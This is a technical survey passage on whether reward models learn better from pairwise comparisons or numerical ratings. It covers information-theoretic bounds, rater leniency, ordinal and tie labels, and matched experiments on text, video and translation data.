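| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 59% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 31% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 14% |

When two responses are equally good, reducing the rater's impression to a choice loses only a quarter of the information. When the gap in quality is 3, the reduction loses most of the information. The better response wins nearly every time at a gap of 3 and would also do so at a gap of 4, so one more win hardly narrows down the size of the gap.

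A label gives the most information about the size of the gap between two responses when they are close, but finding out which is better takes more labels when the gap is small. According to a bound in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, any procedure that gets the order right 95% of the time needs at least 81 comparisons when the gap is 0.2 and at least 2 when the gap is 2.

Most pairs have only one label, so the calculation above describes what a label adds to a pool of similar pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), reward models can learn the size of gaps from such data partly because neural networks are smooth, meaning they give similar pairs similar scores.

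### What separate raters cost

Two ratings also measure the gap, through their difference. To put the two kinds of label on an equal footing, assume that the random errors in the ratings combine into the same logistic noise, which has a variance of $\pi^2/3\approx3.29$. If different people rate A and B, and leniency varies between people with variance $t$, the variance of the difference rises to $3.29+2t$. With least squares, the information is one divided by this variance, so one comparison beats two ratings when

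$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}<3.29+2t.$$

At a gap of 0, the left side is 4 and the crossover is at $t\approx0.36$. Each rating's random error has a variance of 1.64 here, so leniency makes up 18% of a rating's total error variance at the crossover.

| Gap | Leniency variance $t$ at the crossover | Leniency's share of the error in a rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 35% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 65% |
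| 3 | 9.4 | 85% |

Least squares ignores the exact shape of the noise, and a method that used that shape would move the crossover slightly in favour of ratings. Counting by judgement favours comparisons, because rating a pair of responses takes two judgements. Two comparisons of equally good responses carry 0.5 units of information in total, against 0.30 for two ratings, even with no leniency. Comparisons are more informative per judgement up to a gap in quality of about 1.5. Their advantage shrinks when a prompt has many responses, because each rating then contributes to several differences.

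If one person rates both responses, their leniency cancels in the difference, and two ratings teach more than one comparison at every gap. A loss on rating differences uses this, but Lee and colleagues proved that it is not always the better loss for linear models. Rounding ratings to steps of width $w$ adds about $w^2/12$ to the variance of each rating, so steps about two units wide are as harmful as leniency is at the first crossover.

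Raters' scales can differ by more than a constant, and a common remedy is to keep only each person's ranking. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) questions discarding the scores. Suppose a lenient rater would give the better of two responses a 9 and the worse a 7, while a harsh rater would give them a 4 and a 2. Each rates one response, assigned at random, so there are no rankings to use. The lenient rater's response always scores higher, but the difference is 7 points when that response is the better one and 3 points when it is the worse one. A developer who picks the higher score 80% of the time after the wide difference and 60% after the narrow one is right 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, which averages 60%. Any rule that favours the higher score more strongly as the difference grows will beat a coin flip, even if the developer doesn't know either rater's scale.

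### Whether comparing and rating are equally noisy

The crossover assumes that people who compare two responses make the same random errors as people who rate both. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks and randomly assigned each worker to either give numbers, such as the ages of people in photographs, or say which of two items had the higher number. They then converted each worker's numbers into comparisons.

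| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring, then converting |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of an advertising slogan | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% |

The last two tasks have no right answers, so those figures show how often workers disagreed. Comparing was more accurate, or more consistent, in six of the seven tasks. Differences in leniency between workers don't explain this, because both numbers in each converted comparison came from the same worker. If all pairs in a task had the same gap and the noise were normally distributed, the results from the five tasks with right answers would imply that scoring has 1.3 to 2.7 times the noise variance of comparing. At a gap of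 0, a factor of 1.22 is enough for one comparison to teach more than two ratings.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), reports errors of 17% and 46% for city distances, while the later version reports 17% and 20%. Also, in most of these tasks people judge a quantity they can perceive or count, which is easier to define than the quality of a chatbot's answer.

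The 2015 study also combined the answers of five workers at a time into estimates for whole sets of items. Comparisons produced the better ranking in all three tasks that the researchers could analyse this way. Comparisons also had lower squared error for distances and musical notes, but scores had slightly lower error for spelling mistakes.

### What the bounds can and can't settle

Both versions of the study derive minimax bounds, which give the worst-case error of the best possible method. Suppose $d$ items share $n$ labels equally. With scores whose noise has variance $\sigma_c^2$, the squared error per item is $\sigma_c^2d/n$. With comparisons whose noise has variance $\sigma_o^2$, it is between two constant multiples of $\sigma_o^2d/n$. Doubling the labels halves the error in both cases, even though a comparison records only one bit. Which format is better therefore depends on the noise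 and the range of quality, not on the number of items or labels.

The constants are too loose to show which format is better. In the 2014 version, the lower constant is $0.0008\kappa$ and the upper constant is $5/\kappa^2$, with $\kappa=\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $B$ is the largest possible quality. If $B$ equals $\sigma_o$, the upper constant is more than 500 million times the lower one. Shah and colleagues suggest instead trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

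### Which responses annotators compare

The error also depends on which pairs annotators see. Suppose $n$ comparisons of ten responses of similar quality are spread evenly over the chosen pairs, and one comparison measures the quality gap between two responses with variance $v$. If annotators compare only neighbours in a chain, the gap between the two ends is the sum of nine estimated gaps, each based on $n/9$ comparisons, so its variance is $81v/n$. If they compare every response with one central response, the gap between any two others is the sum of two such estimates, so its variance is $18v/n$. If they compare all 45 pairs, the variance of the gap between any two responses is $9v/n$.

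Shah and colleagues prove more generally that the total squared error over $d$ items grows as $d^2/n$ when annotators compare all pairs, or every item with a central one, or pairs in certain sparse but well-connected networks. If the compared pairs form a chain, or two groups joined by a single pair, the error grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$. Ratings don't depend on such links, because annotators judge each item against the scale.

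A chain sorted by quality has one advantage, which is that it compares responses of similar quality, and those comparisons are the most informative. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) varies the gaps in quality by multiplying all the true rewards by a factor. When the factor is small, choices are nearly random but link the responses well. As it grows, choices become more decisive and the links weaken. Choosing the rejected responses to improve the links raised accuracy only when the factor was large, because with a small factor the choices were too noisy for better links to help. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) uses the same two quantities, how decisive the choices are and how well they link the responses, to analyse data in which the preferred response is the best of several samples.

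A dataset with only two responses per prompt leaves no choice of pairs.

### Bounds for Bradley-Terry reward models

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a linear head on $d$ frozen features. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct with true weights $w^*$, the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat w$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

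$$\|\hat w-w^*\|_\Sigma\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}}.$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the score gaps of the training pairs, and $C$ is a fixed constant. $L$ and $B$ limit the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, so no score can exceed $LB$. The formula leaves out a small regularisation term, which is needed if the training pairs don't cover every direction of the features.

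Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, as it does for the noise term in linear regression. The difference from linear regression is $\gamma$, which equals $p(1-p)$ at a gap of $LB$. It shrinks exponentially as the range of scores grows, and the required number of comparisons grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so raising $LB$ from 2 to 5 multiplies that number by about 250. Part of this increase comes from looseness in the proof. The information calculation gives a factor of only 16 for moving every pair from a gap of 2 to a gap of 5, and real datasets contain many closer pairs.

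*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factor to the flat ends of the logistic curve. An error of one percentage point in a predicted preference means an error of 0.04 in the score gap when the true gap is 0, but about 0.22 when it is 3. If an improved policy's responses are always compared with those of its weak predecessor, they win almost regardless of how good they are, and the labels stop being useful for improving the policy further.

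Chen and colleagues propose fixing this by updating the opponent. Their algorithm trains in stages, and the policy from one stage supplies the second response in each pair during the next. They prove that the number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially with the reward range, the first such guarantee for RLHF that collects labels during training. When the range is fixed, learning from comparisons may take little more data than learning from numerical rewards. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) derives bounds of the same order for both kinds of feedback when a policy trains with a KL penalty.

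A reward model can be accurate on the training pairs and still lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which picking the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large the number of comparisons $n$. The estimate for a rarely compared response can be far too high, and the policy then picks that response. They propose judging each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, a method called pessimism. The loss then shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, provided the comparisons cover the features of the best responses. They see the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a rough substitute for pessimism.

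### When only the ratings are biased

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) make the most direct theoretical comparison of the two formats in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. They study an offline contextual bandit, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset which response to choose for each prompt. Each combination of prompt and response has its own reward estimate, so data about one response does not inform the estimates for similar responses.

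In their model, a response with true reward $r$ gets a rating of $h(r,\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and $h$ can distort both the reward and the noise. The average rating, $\bar h(r)$, must rise with $r$, so enough ratings would still reveal the right order. Their main example, for rewards between 0 and 1, is

$$h(r,\varepsilon)=r^2+r^2\varepsilon|\varepsilon|,\qquad \bar h(r)=r^2.$$

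Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never raises it, so this model does not fit their description of opinionated people who rate bad responses even lower and good ones even higher. Squaring compresses differences at the bottom of the scale, where rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, and stretches them at the top.

The algorithm for ratings is also pessimistic. It averages the ratings of each response, subtracts a penalty that is larger for responses with few ratings, and chooses the highest result. Ji and colleagues prove three things about it:

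1. If the data are only sure to include the best responses, and the noise produces more extreme values than a normal distribution, the algorithm can keep losing a fixed amount of reward no matter how large the dataset is. A bad response with a few wildly high ratings can win, because a penalty based only on the variance is too small.
2. If the data cover every response equally, the worst-case loss is at least a constant times $\bar h^{-1}(\sqrt{V/n})$, where $V$ limits the variance of the ratings. In the example, this shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$.
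3. If the algorithm knows the exact distribution of the noise, it converges even with the weaker coverage, but still at the slower rate.

The slower rate comes from undoing the bias. With squared rewards, an error of 0.01 in an average rating can correspond to a difference of 0.1 in true reward. Halving the loss then takes 16 times as many ratings.

For comparisons, the analysis assumes that people choose according to Bradley-Terry on the true rewards, and it adapts a result of Zhu and colleagues. The bound on the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. One of the bound's constants, $1/\gamma$, is about 22,000 with rewards up to 1, ten prompts and ten responses to each. Even with the other constants set to one, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 50 billion comparisons. Most of that number is an artefact of the proof, since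 the algorithm never considers score gaps above 2.

The comparisons do better largely because the analysis assumes that the ratings have bias and, in the first result, extreme noise, while the comparisons have neither. It also assumes that the bias is the same for every annotator, which leaves out differences in leniency, the usual argument for comparisons.

### When comparisons are biased too

Ji and colleagues test this by assuming that people compare responses according to the biased rewards, $\bar h(r)$. They take one prompt with two responses, keep the biased rewards between 0 and 1, and give the ratings additive noise with variance $\sigma^2$. They prove that the number of ratings needed to find the better response is less than $0.25\sigma^2$ times the number of comparisons. Finding the better response would then take fewer ratings than comparisons whenever $\sigma^2$ is at most 4.

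That constant looks too favourable to ratings. With normal noise and $n$ ratings split equally between the responses, the estimated gap has a variance of $4\sigma^2/n$. With $n$ comparisons of close responses, the variance is $4/n$. Ratings therefore need about $\sigma^2$ times as many labels as comparisons, and the two methods break even when $\sigma^2 = 1$. That is still a standard deviation as wide as the whole range of rewards, so ratings need far fewer labels if the raters are at all careful.

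But the setting also makes comparisons very noisy. With rewards between 0 and 1, people prefer the best possible response to the worst only 73% of the time. If the errors in ratings were as large as those behind the choices, $\sigma^2$ would be 1.64 and comparisons would need fewer labels. The theorem does show that comparisons have no automatic advantage if they have the same bias as ratings. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people are less biased when comparing, but the theory can't confirm this because it assumes it.

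*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models a bias that affects comparisons in particular by multiplying the gap by an attention factor $\beta$. If people have no default preference, A wins with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. One choice then carries information of $\beta^2p(1-p)$, so halving attention quarters the information. An even split can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one contains a serious error that annotators rarely notice. In the second case, the labels look like those from the most informative pairs in the first table but carry almost no information.

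More labels don't help if people's attention varies between pairs. Suppose A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time because C's flaw is obvious beside B. The majority is right about every pair. But when each pair has the same number of labels, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by total wins. With 100 labels per pair, A wins 120 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 128, so B ranks first.

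The paper looks for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The best-fitting scores leave 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, while chance alone would leave about 2.5%. The excess is statistically significant but small. After correction for noise, using a single score per model loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison. Pooling different people and prompts can produce the same pattern, so this isn't direct evidence of limited attention. The result does suggest that a single score describes average preferences between models quite well, but it provides little evidence about individual responses.

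### What ties and degrees of preference add

Distant pairs teach little because a choice records only the direction of the preference, and a label for its strength can recover much of what is lost. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, model such labels with ordered logistic regression. The annotator's noisy impression of the gap falls between two thresholds, and the label records which two. With thresholds $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\dots$, the probability of level $k$ is

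$$P(k)=\sigma(\zeta_k-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_{k-1}-\Delta),$$

where the lowest and highest levels extend to minus and plus infinity. If the thresholds are known and the same for everyone, one label carries information of $\tfrac13\big(1-\sum_kP(k)^3\big)$. With only two levels, this reduces to $p(1-p)$. The table gives the share of the full 1/3 for a plain choice, for a choice with a tie option that covers impressions between −0.5 and 0.5, and for a six-level scale with thresholds at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

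| Gap | Plain choice | With ties | Six levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 1 | 59% | 75% | 95% |
| 2 | 31% | 45% | 86% |
| 3 | 14% | 21% | 61% |

A tie option makes comparisons more informative at every quality gap, but six levels of preference help most when the pair is far apart in quality. At a gap of 3, a six-level label carries more than four times as much information as a plain choice. The gain would be smaller if annotators differed in how they used "much better", just as differences in leniency make ratings less informative.

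Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds together with the reward model. They criticise the margin and scaled losses because neither follows from a model of how people pick a level, and because developers must choose the margins or weights by hand. Learned thresholds need regularisation because, once every training pair is in the right interval, training can still lower the loss by enlarging all the scores and thresholds together. On held-out data, their models predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85% of the time.

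Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) take another approach in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treating each label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first response. "Slightly better" might be coded as 0.75 and a tie as 0.5, and the reward model is trained on these values with cross-entropy. They assume only that the labels are right on average, so if 80% of people prefer the first response, the labels for that pair must average 0.8. Under this assumption, they prove that finer labels reduce the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

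When the true share is 80%, plain choices have a variance of 0.16. With ties, labels can still average 0.8 with a variance of 0.06 at best, by being 0.5 in 40% of cases and 1 in the rest. With five levels, the variance can fall to 0.01, if labels are 0.75 in 80% of cases and 1 in the rest. In the best case, labels with ties would carry information of at least 0.43 about the gap, more than the 1/3 in a direct record of one person's noisy impression, so annotators could produce them only if they knew something about other people's preferences as well as their own. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, but people may not be able to estimate that.

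In theory, current practice also wastes useful comparisons. For Llama 3, Meta collected preferences at four levels of strength, merged the top two levels and discarded the comparisons in the lower two. If the noise in annotators' choices is random, a label that records only which response is better is most informative for the discarded pairs. Discarding them makes more sense if annotators decide close cases by something irrelevant, such as length.

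The loss also affects how much a reward model learns from a ranking of several responses. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting each ranking into pairs, as the developers of InstructGPT did, gives estimates that converge to the right weights, but those from fitting the probability of the whole ranking have lower variance in large samples.

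## Experiments that train both models on matched data

Theory does not settle which kind of label makes the better reward model. Most published experiments that train both models change the label and the loss together, and their results conflict. On one text dataset, regression and Bradley-Terry performed equally well with a large model, but regression performed much better with smaller ones. On video data, Bradley-Terry performed better.

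### Exact scores in robotics and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran the earliest of these tests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A program with access to the true rewards replaced the human annotators. For one reward model, it labelled which of two short clips of an agent's behaviour had earned more reward. For the other, it labelled each clip with its exact total reward, which the model learned to predict with squared error. The team then trained agents on each reward model and measured the true reward they earned. Each reward model had 700 labels in simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 in Atari games.

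Comparisons worked much better than exact totals in the robotics tasks, even though exact totals contain more information. In the Atari games, the two methods performed very differently, but neither was consistently better.

Christiano and colleagues think the scale of the rewards is the likely reason. If a clumsy robot earns 1 in a clip and a skilled one earns 100, a prediction that is 10% off has an error of 0.1 for the clumsy robot and 10 for the skilled one. Under squared error, the gradient on the predicted reward is then 100 times as large for the skilled robot's clip. When the model is trained on comparisons, the gradient on a score never exceeds 1. In the Atari games the team clipped the rewards, so the regression had to predict little more than their sign, which avoided the problem.

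Human ratings from 1 to 5 vary far less than this, so the robotics result is weak evidence about quality predictors for text. The program also made no mistakes, so the experiment didn't test the team's main reason for choosing comparisons, which was that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores.

### Both models at 70 billion parameters

The best-known experiments on text use RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the preferred response higher. The overall score is the average accuracy over four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a good one. Safety pairs a refusal of an unsafe request with a response that complies, and Reasoning pairs correct maths and code with incorrect versions.

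Wang and colleagues trained all their models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained the regression models on the HelpSteer2 ratings of about 20,000 responses, and the comparison models on 6,766 pairs drawn from those responses. The two types of model differed in both their training labels and their loss functions.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
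| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, strength as a margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, strength as a weight | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry, started from the helpfulness model | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
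| Margin, started from the helpfulness model | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Weight, started from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best regression model beat the best comparison model trained from scratch by 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that label format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of each preference. The margin loss fits this explanation poorly, because it also uses the strength labels but scored no better than plain Bradley-Terry.

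Each overall score also has a standard error of about half a point, given the number of test pairs. The team tried three learning rates for each model, evaluated up to four checkpoints from each run, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so each reported score is the best of about a dozen on the test itself. The 1.5-point gap between helpfulness regression and plain Bradley-Terry is probably real, but a 0.3-point gap is too small to show which model is better.

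All three comparison models scored higher when their training started from the helpfulness model. The extrapolated version, for which the team searched nearly 30 settings, led a public leaderboard of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. The opposite order did not help: a regression model that started from a comparison model scored 92.2, compared with 93.0 for regression alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that a comparison model's scores start so far outside the 0 to 4 rating scale that the regression begins with a very large loss.

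One experiment in the study changes only the labels. The team converted the HelpSteer2 ratings into pairs and trained on them with the same loss and starting model that had produced the score of 93.7. The resulting model scored 92.9, slightly below the regression model it started from. Direct comparisons therefore added something that the ratings lacked, though the gain of 0.8 points is small. For comparison, removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench, out of about 10,000, lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3.

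Wang and colleagues also trained models that read both responses and state in words which is better. The best of these scored 90.0, below every model that scores responses one at a time. Having them write out the annotators' reasons first lowered the score to 88.1.

### The same data on 40 smaller models

Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison on 40 chat models with up to 10.3 billion parameters and got a very different result. Regression beat Bradley-Terry on 37 of the 40. The table shows average RewardBench scores by model size.

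| Parameters | Number of models | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 5 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 17 |
| Over 6 billion | 21 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16 |
| All | 40 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 13 |

Ahrabian and colleagues say that the gap is much smaller for strong models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and suggest that it could close by 70 billion parameters, which would fit Wang and colleagues' result. Their own scores don't support this. Gemma-2-9B has a gap of 15.8 points, above the average, and Falcon3-10B, the biggest model in the study, has the largest gap, 28.2 points. The gap is smallest among the smallest models, mainly because their regression scores are also low.

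The comparison models did badly even on easy pairs. On Chat, which pairs good responses with bad ones, the regression models averaged 93% and the comparison models 74%. The comparison model built on Falcon3-7B scored 50.6%, about chance, while the regression model built on it scored 96.6%. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with plain Bradley-Terry on the same pairs reached 97.5%. A model that scores near chance on Chat after training on thousands of examples has probably failed to train properly, so its score is little evidence of what a model can learn from the labels.

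The training schedules support the same conclusion. The comparison models made one pass through 6,766 pairs in batches of 64, which is about 106 weight updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 20. The regression models made two passes through about 20,000 ratings, or roughly 625 updates. Training the comparison models for longer might not have helped, because Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry, and Wang and colleagues found that a second pass made their comparison models worse. With so few pairs, a comparison model may not learn enough in one pass but may start to overfit if given a second.

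The regression models had another advantage because they benefited from both kinds of label. Each predicted five attributes, which Ahrabian and colleagues had to combine into one score. They used the comparison labels to choose the weights that ordered the most validation pairs correctly.

### Video ratings and comparisons from the same annotators

The best evidence for comparisons comes from video. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called VideoReward and collected both kinds of label from the same professional annotators. Twelve video generators produced 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, and the team arranged the videos into 182,000 pairs. Annotators judged visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched the prompt. On each criterion, they chose a winner or declared a tie, and also rated each video from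 1 to 5. Three people labelled each sample, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

Liu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on larger and larger subsets of the data, once by regression on the ratings and once with Bradley-Terry on the comparisons. They measured accuracy on 13,000 held-out pairs with new prompts. Both methods improved with more data, and Bradley-Terry was more accurate at every subset size. The team attributes this to annotators still being able to see which of two videos is better when both deserve the same rating.

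They also tested the finished models on a separate benchmark of 26,500 human-labelled pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on the pairs with a clear winner and then with ties included. When ties are included, a model predicts a tie if two scores are closer than a threshold, which is chosen to give the highest accuracy.

| | Regression, no ties | Bradley-Terry, no ties | Regression, with ties | Bradley-Terry, with ties |
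|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 70.2 | 72.6 | 58.4 | 61.2 |
| Visual quality | 73.6 | 77.1 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| Motion quality | 65.6 | 73.5 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Match to the prompt | 71.0 | 71.6 | 52.6 | 53.1 |

Bradley-Terry does better than regression in every row when the test excludes ties, and its lead is largest for motion quality. When the test includes ties, regression does better on visual quality and motion quality. Plain Bradley-Terry never trains on tied pairs, and Liu and colleagues found that it often gives two tied videos very different scores. Regression trains on those videos and learns to give them similar scores if their ratings are equal.

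The team fixed this with a version of Bradley-Terry that treats a tie as a third outcome. At the setting they chose, two videos with equal scores have a two-thirds chance of tying. With ties included, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 60.5% on visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% on motion, well above regression on both. On pairs with a clear winner, overall accuracy rose slightly, from 72.6% to 73.4%. Comparisons were therefore the better labels in this study, but the usual practice of discarding ties lost some of their benefit.

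The lead disappears on GenAI-Bench, an older benchmark of about 1,900 pairs from another group. Without ties, regression scored 71.1% and Bradley-Terry 71.2%. Most videos in that benchmark come from earlier generators and are shorter and lower in resolution. The team also used only the prompt-match score there. The two methods scored nearly the same on prompt match in the team's own benchmark too, so the results are compatible.

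### Translation metrics

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in three models that grade translations, all built on the same kind of pretrained network. Each model read the source sentence, the translation and a human reference translation. One used regression to predict how much editing a translation needed, from 173,000 examples. Another used regression to predict a score based on marked errors, from 12,000 examples.

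The third was a ranking model, trained on pairs derived from *direct assessments*, in which people rate a translation on a continuous scale. The WMT organisers had turned these ratings into pairs and dropped any pair whose ratings differed by 25 points or less. The model uses a margin loss instead of Bradley-Terry. This loss moves the better translation's embedding closer to the source and the reference than the worse one's, by at least a fixed margin, and the model's score depends on those distances.

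Rei and colleagues tested all three models on pairs of translations from WMT's 2019 contest. For translation out of English, the ranking model did best on seven of eight language pairs. The models' rank correlations convert to average accuracies of about 79% for the ranking model, 76% for regression on marked errors and 75% for regression on editing effort.

The models' training data weren't matched, so the ranking model's apparent advantage may not come from ranking. The ranking model trained on the 2017 and 2018 editions of the dataset used for the test. The regression models trained on different judgements of different texts, and the marked errors came from customer-support chats. The ranking model's pairs were also converted from ratings, so the experiment doesn't compare ratings with direct human comparisons.

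The same company soon trained the missing model, a regression on direct assessments, as *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes. Later users know COMET as a regression model. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), for example, presents it as a model that learns to predict human scores. This is probably because users want to average the scores over many sentences, and training a model to rank does not require it to score different sentences on one scale.

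*ReMedy* (Shaomu Tan and Christof Monz, 2025) treats translation grading as reward modelling and returns to learning from pairs instead of regressing on noisy ratings. Its 9-billion-parameter model outperformed larger regression models from earlier WMT contests. The regression models used different pretrained networks, so the pairwise loss may not explain the whole improvement.

### Changing only the loss

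*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* compares the Bradley-Terry loss with a classification loss on identical comparisons. The classifier is trained on individual responses, each labeled as a win or a defeat, as in *SparseRM*, and its log-odds of winning serve as the score. Because it doesn't need pairs during training, it can be trained with any standard classification software.

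The researchers simulated annotators with strong open reward models, which gave every response a "true" score. A simulated annotator chose the better response with probability $\sigma(k\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap and $k$ is the annotator's skill. The reward models being tested were small neural networks trained on frozen text embeddings, mostly with 40,000 comparisons. To test a reward model, the researchers used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt, then looked up the true score of that response. They ran more than 12,000 set-ups, on six language models and two main datasets.

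The classifiers generally did better and lost less accuracy as the labels got noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. This may partly explain why the classifier did worse than Bradley-Terry in *SparseRM*, if that study's labels were cleaner. The two studies also used different tests. One chose the best of 500 responses, which depends on the highest scores, and the other measured accuracy on pairs, which depends on all the scores.

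The same paper proves that a neural network trained with Bradley-Terry on embeddings eventually learns the true score differences. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in the predicted preferences, measured by a capped form of KL divergence, shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-m/(m+d)},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $d$ is the number of features in the embedding. The constant $m$ is larger when the true reward changes smoothly with the features and when few preferences are nearly certain. If $m=4$ and there are 10 features, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons. With 2,048 features, a normal number for a small language model, it takes more than $10^{150}$ times as many. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit, but it can't explain why 40,000 comparisons are enough. A plausible reason is that real rewards depend on far fewer directions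 than the embedding has.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

In the paper, simulated annotators also compared randomly chosen responses to different prompts, which both losses allow. The resulting reward models were better at choosing among responses to a single prompt, even though they had trained on comparisons across prompts.

This is because responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators often choose the wrong one. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ within each prompt, and $k^2\sigma^2=1$. Annotators then label about 67% of pairs correctly. If average quality also varies between prompts, with variance $3\sigma^2$, comparing responses across prompts quadruples the variance, and annotators label 78% of pairs correctly.

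This can be true even though close pairs are the most informative about the gap between their two responses, because a reward model estimates weights that all pairs share. If a single feature determines quality, one comparison carries information about its weight equal to $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference in the feature, where $p$ is the probability that the first response is preferred. With a weight of 1, that is 0.06 when the gap is 0.5 and 0.42 when the gap is 2, and it peaks at a gap of about 2.4. When most gaps are small, wider ones therefore give more information about the weights.

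To check this, the researchers generated ten responses per prompt. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, training on comparisons within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparing responses across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, comparing across prompts made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs, which are what developers normally have, were nearly as close in quality as the middle-ranked pairs.

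Human annotators may not benefit as much as the simulated ones, which already had a score for every response on a single scale. A person would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax, and could easily judge the prompts instead of the responses.

### Why the results disagree

The table lists what differed between the models in each experiment.

| Experiment | What differed | Result |
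|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Label and loss | Comparisons ahead in robotics, neither in Atari |
| Wang and colleagues, from scratch | Label, loss and number of passes | About level |
| Wang and colleagues, converted ratings | Label | Direct comparisons ahead by 0.8 points |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Label, loss and number of passes | Regression ahead by 13 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Label and loss | Comparisons ahead by 2.4 points |
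| Rei and colleagues | Label, loss and source of the data | Ranking ahead |
| *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* | Loss | Classifier ahead with noisy labels, Bradley-Terry with clean ones |

Lee and colleagues also changed only the loss in their test on frozen Llama features, and learning from differences did better. The conflict that needs explaining is among the three studies that used both human ratings and human comparisons of the same items.

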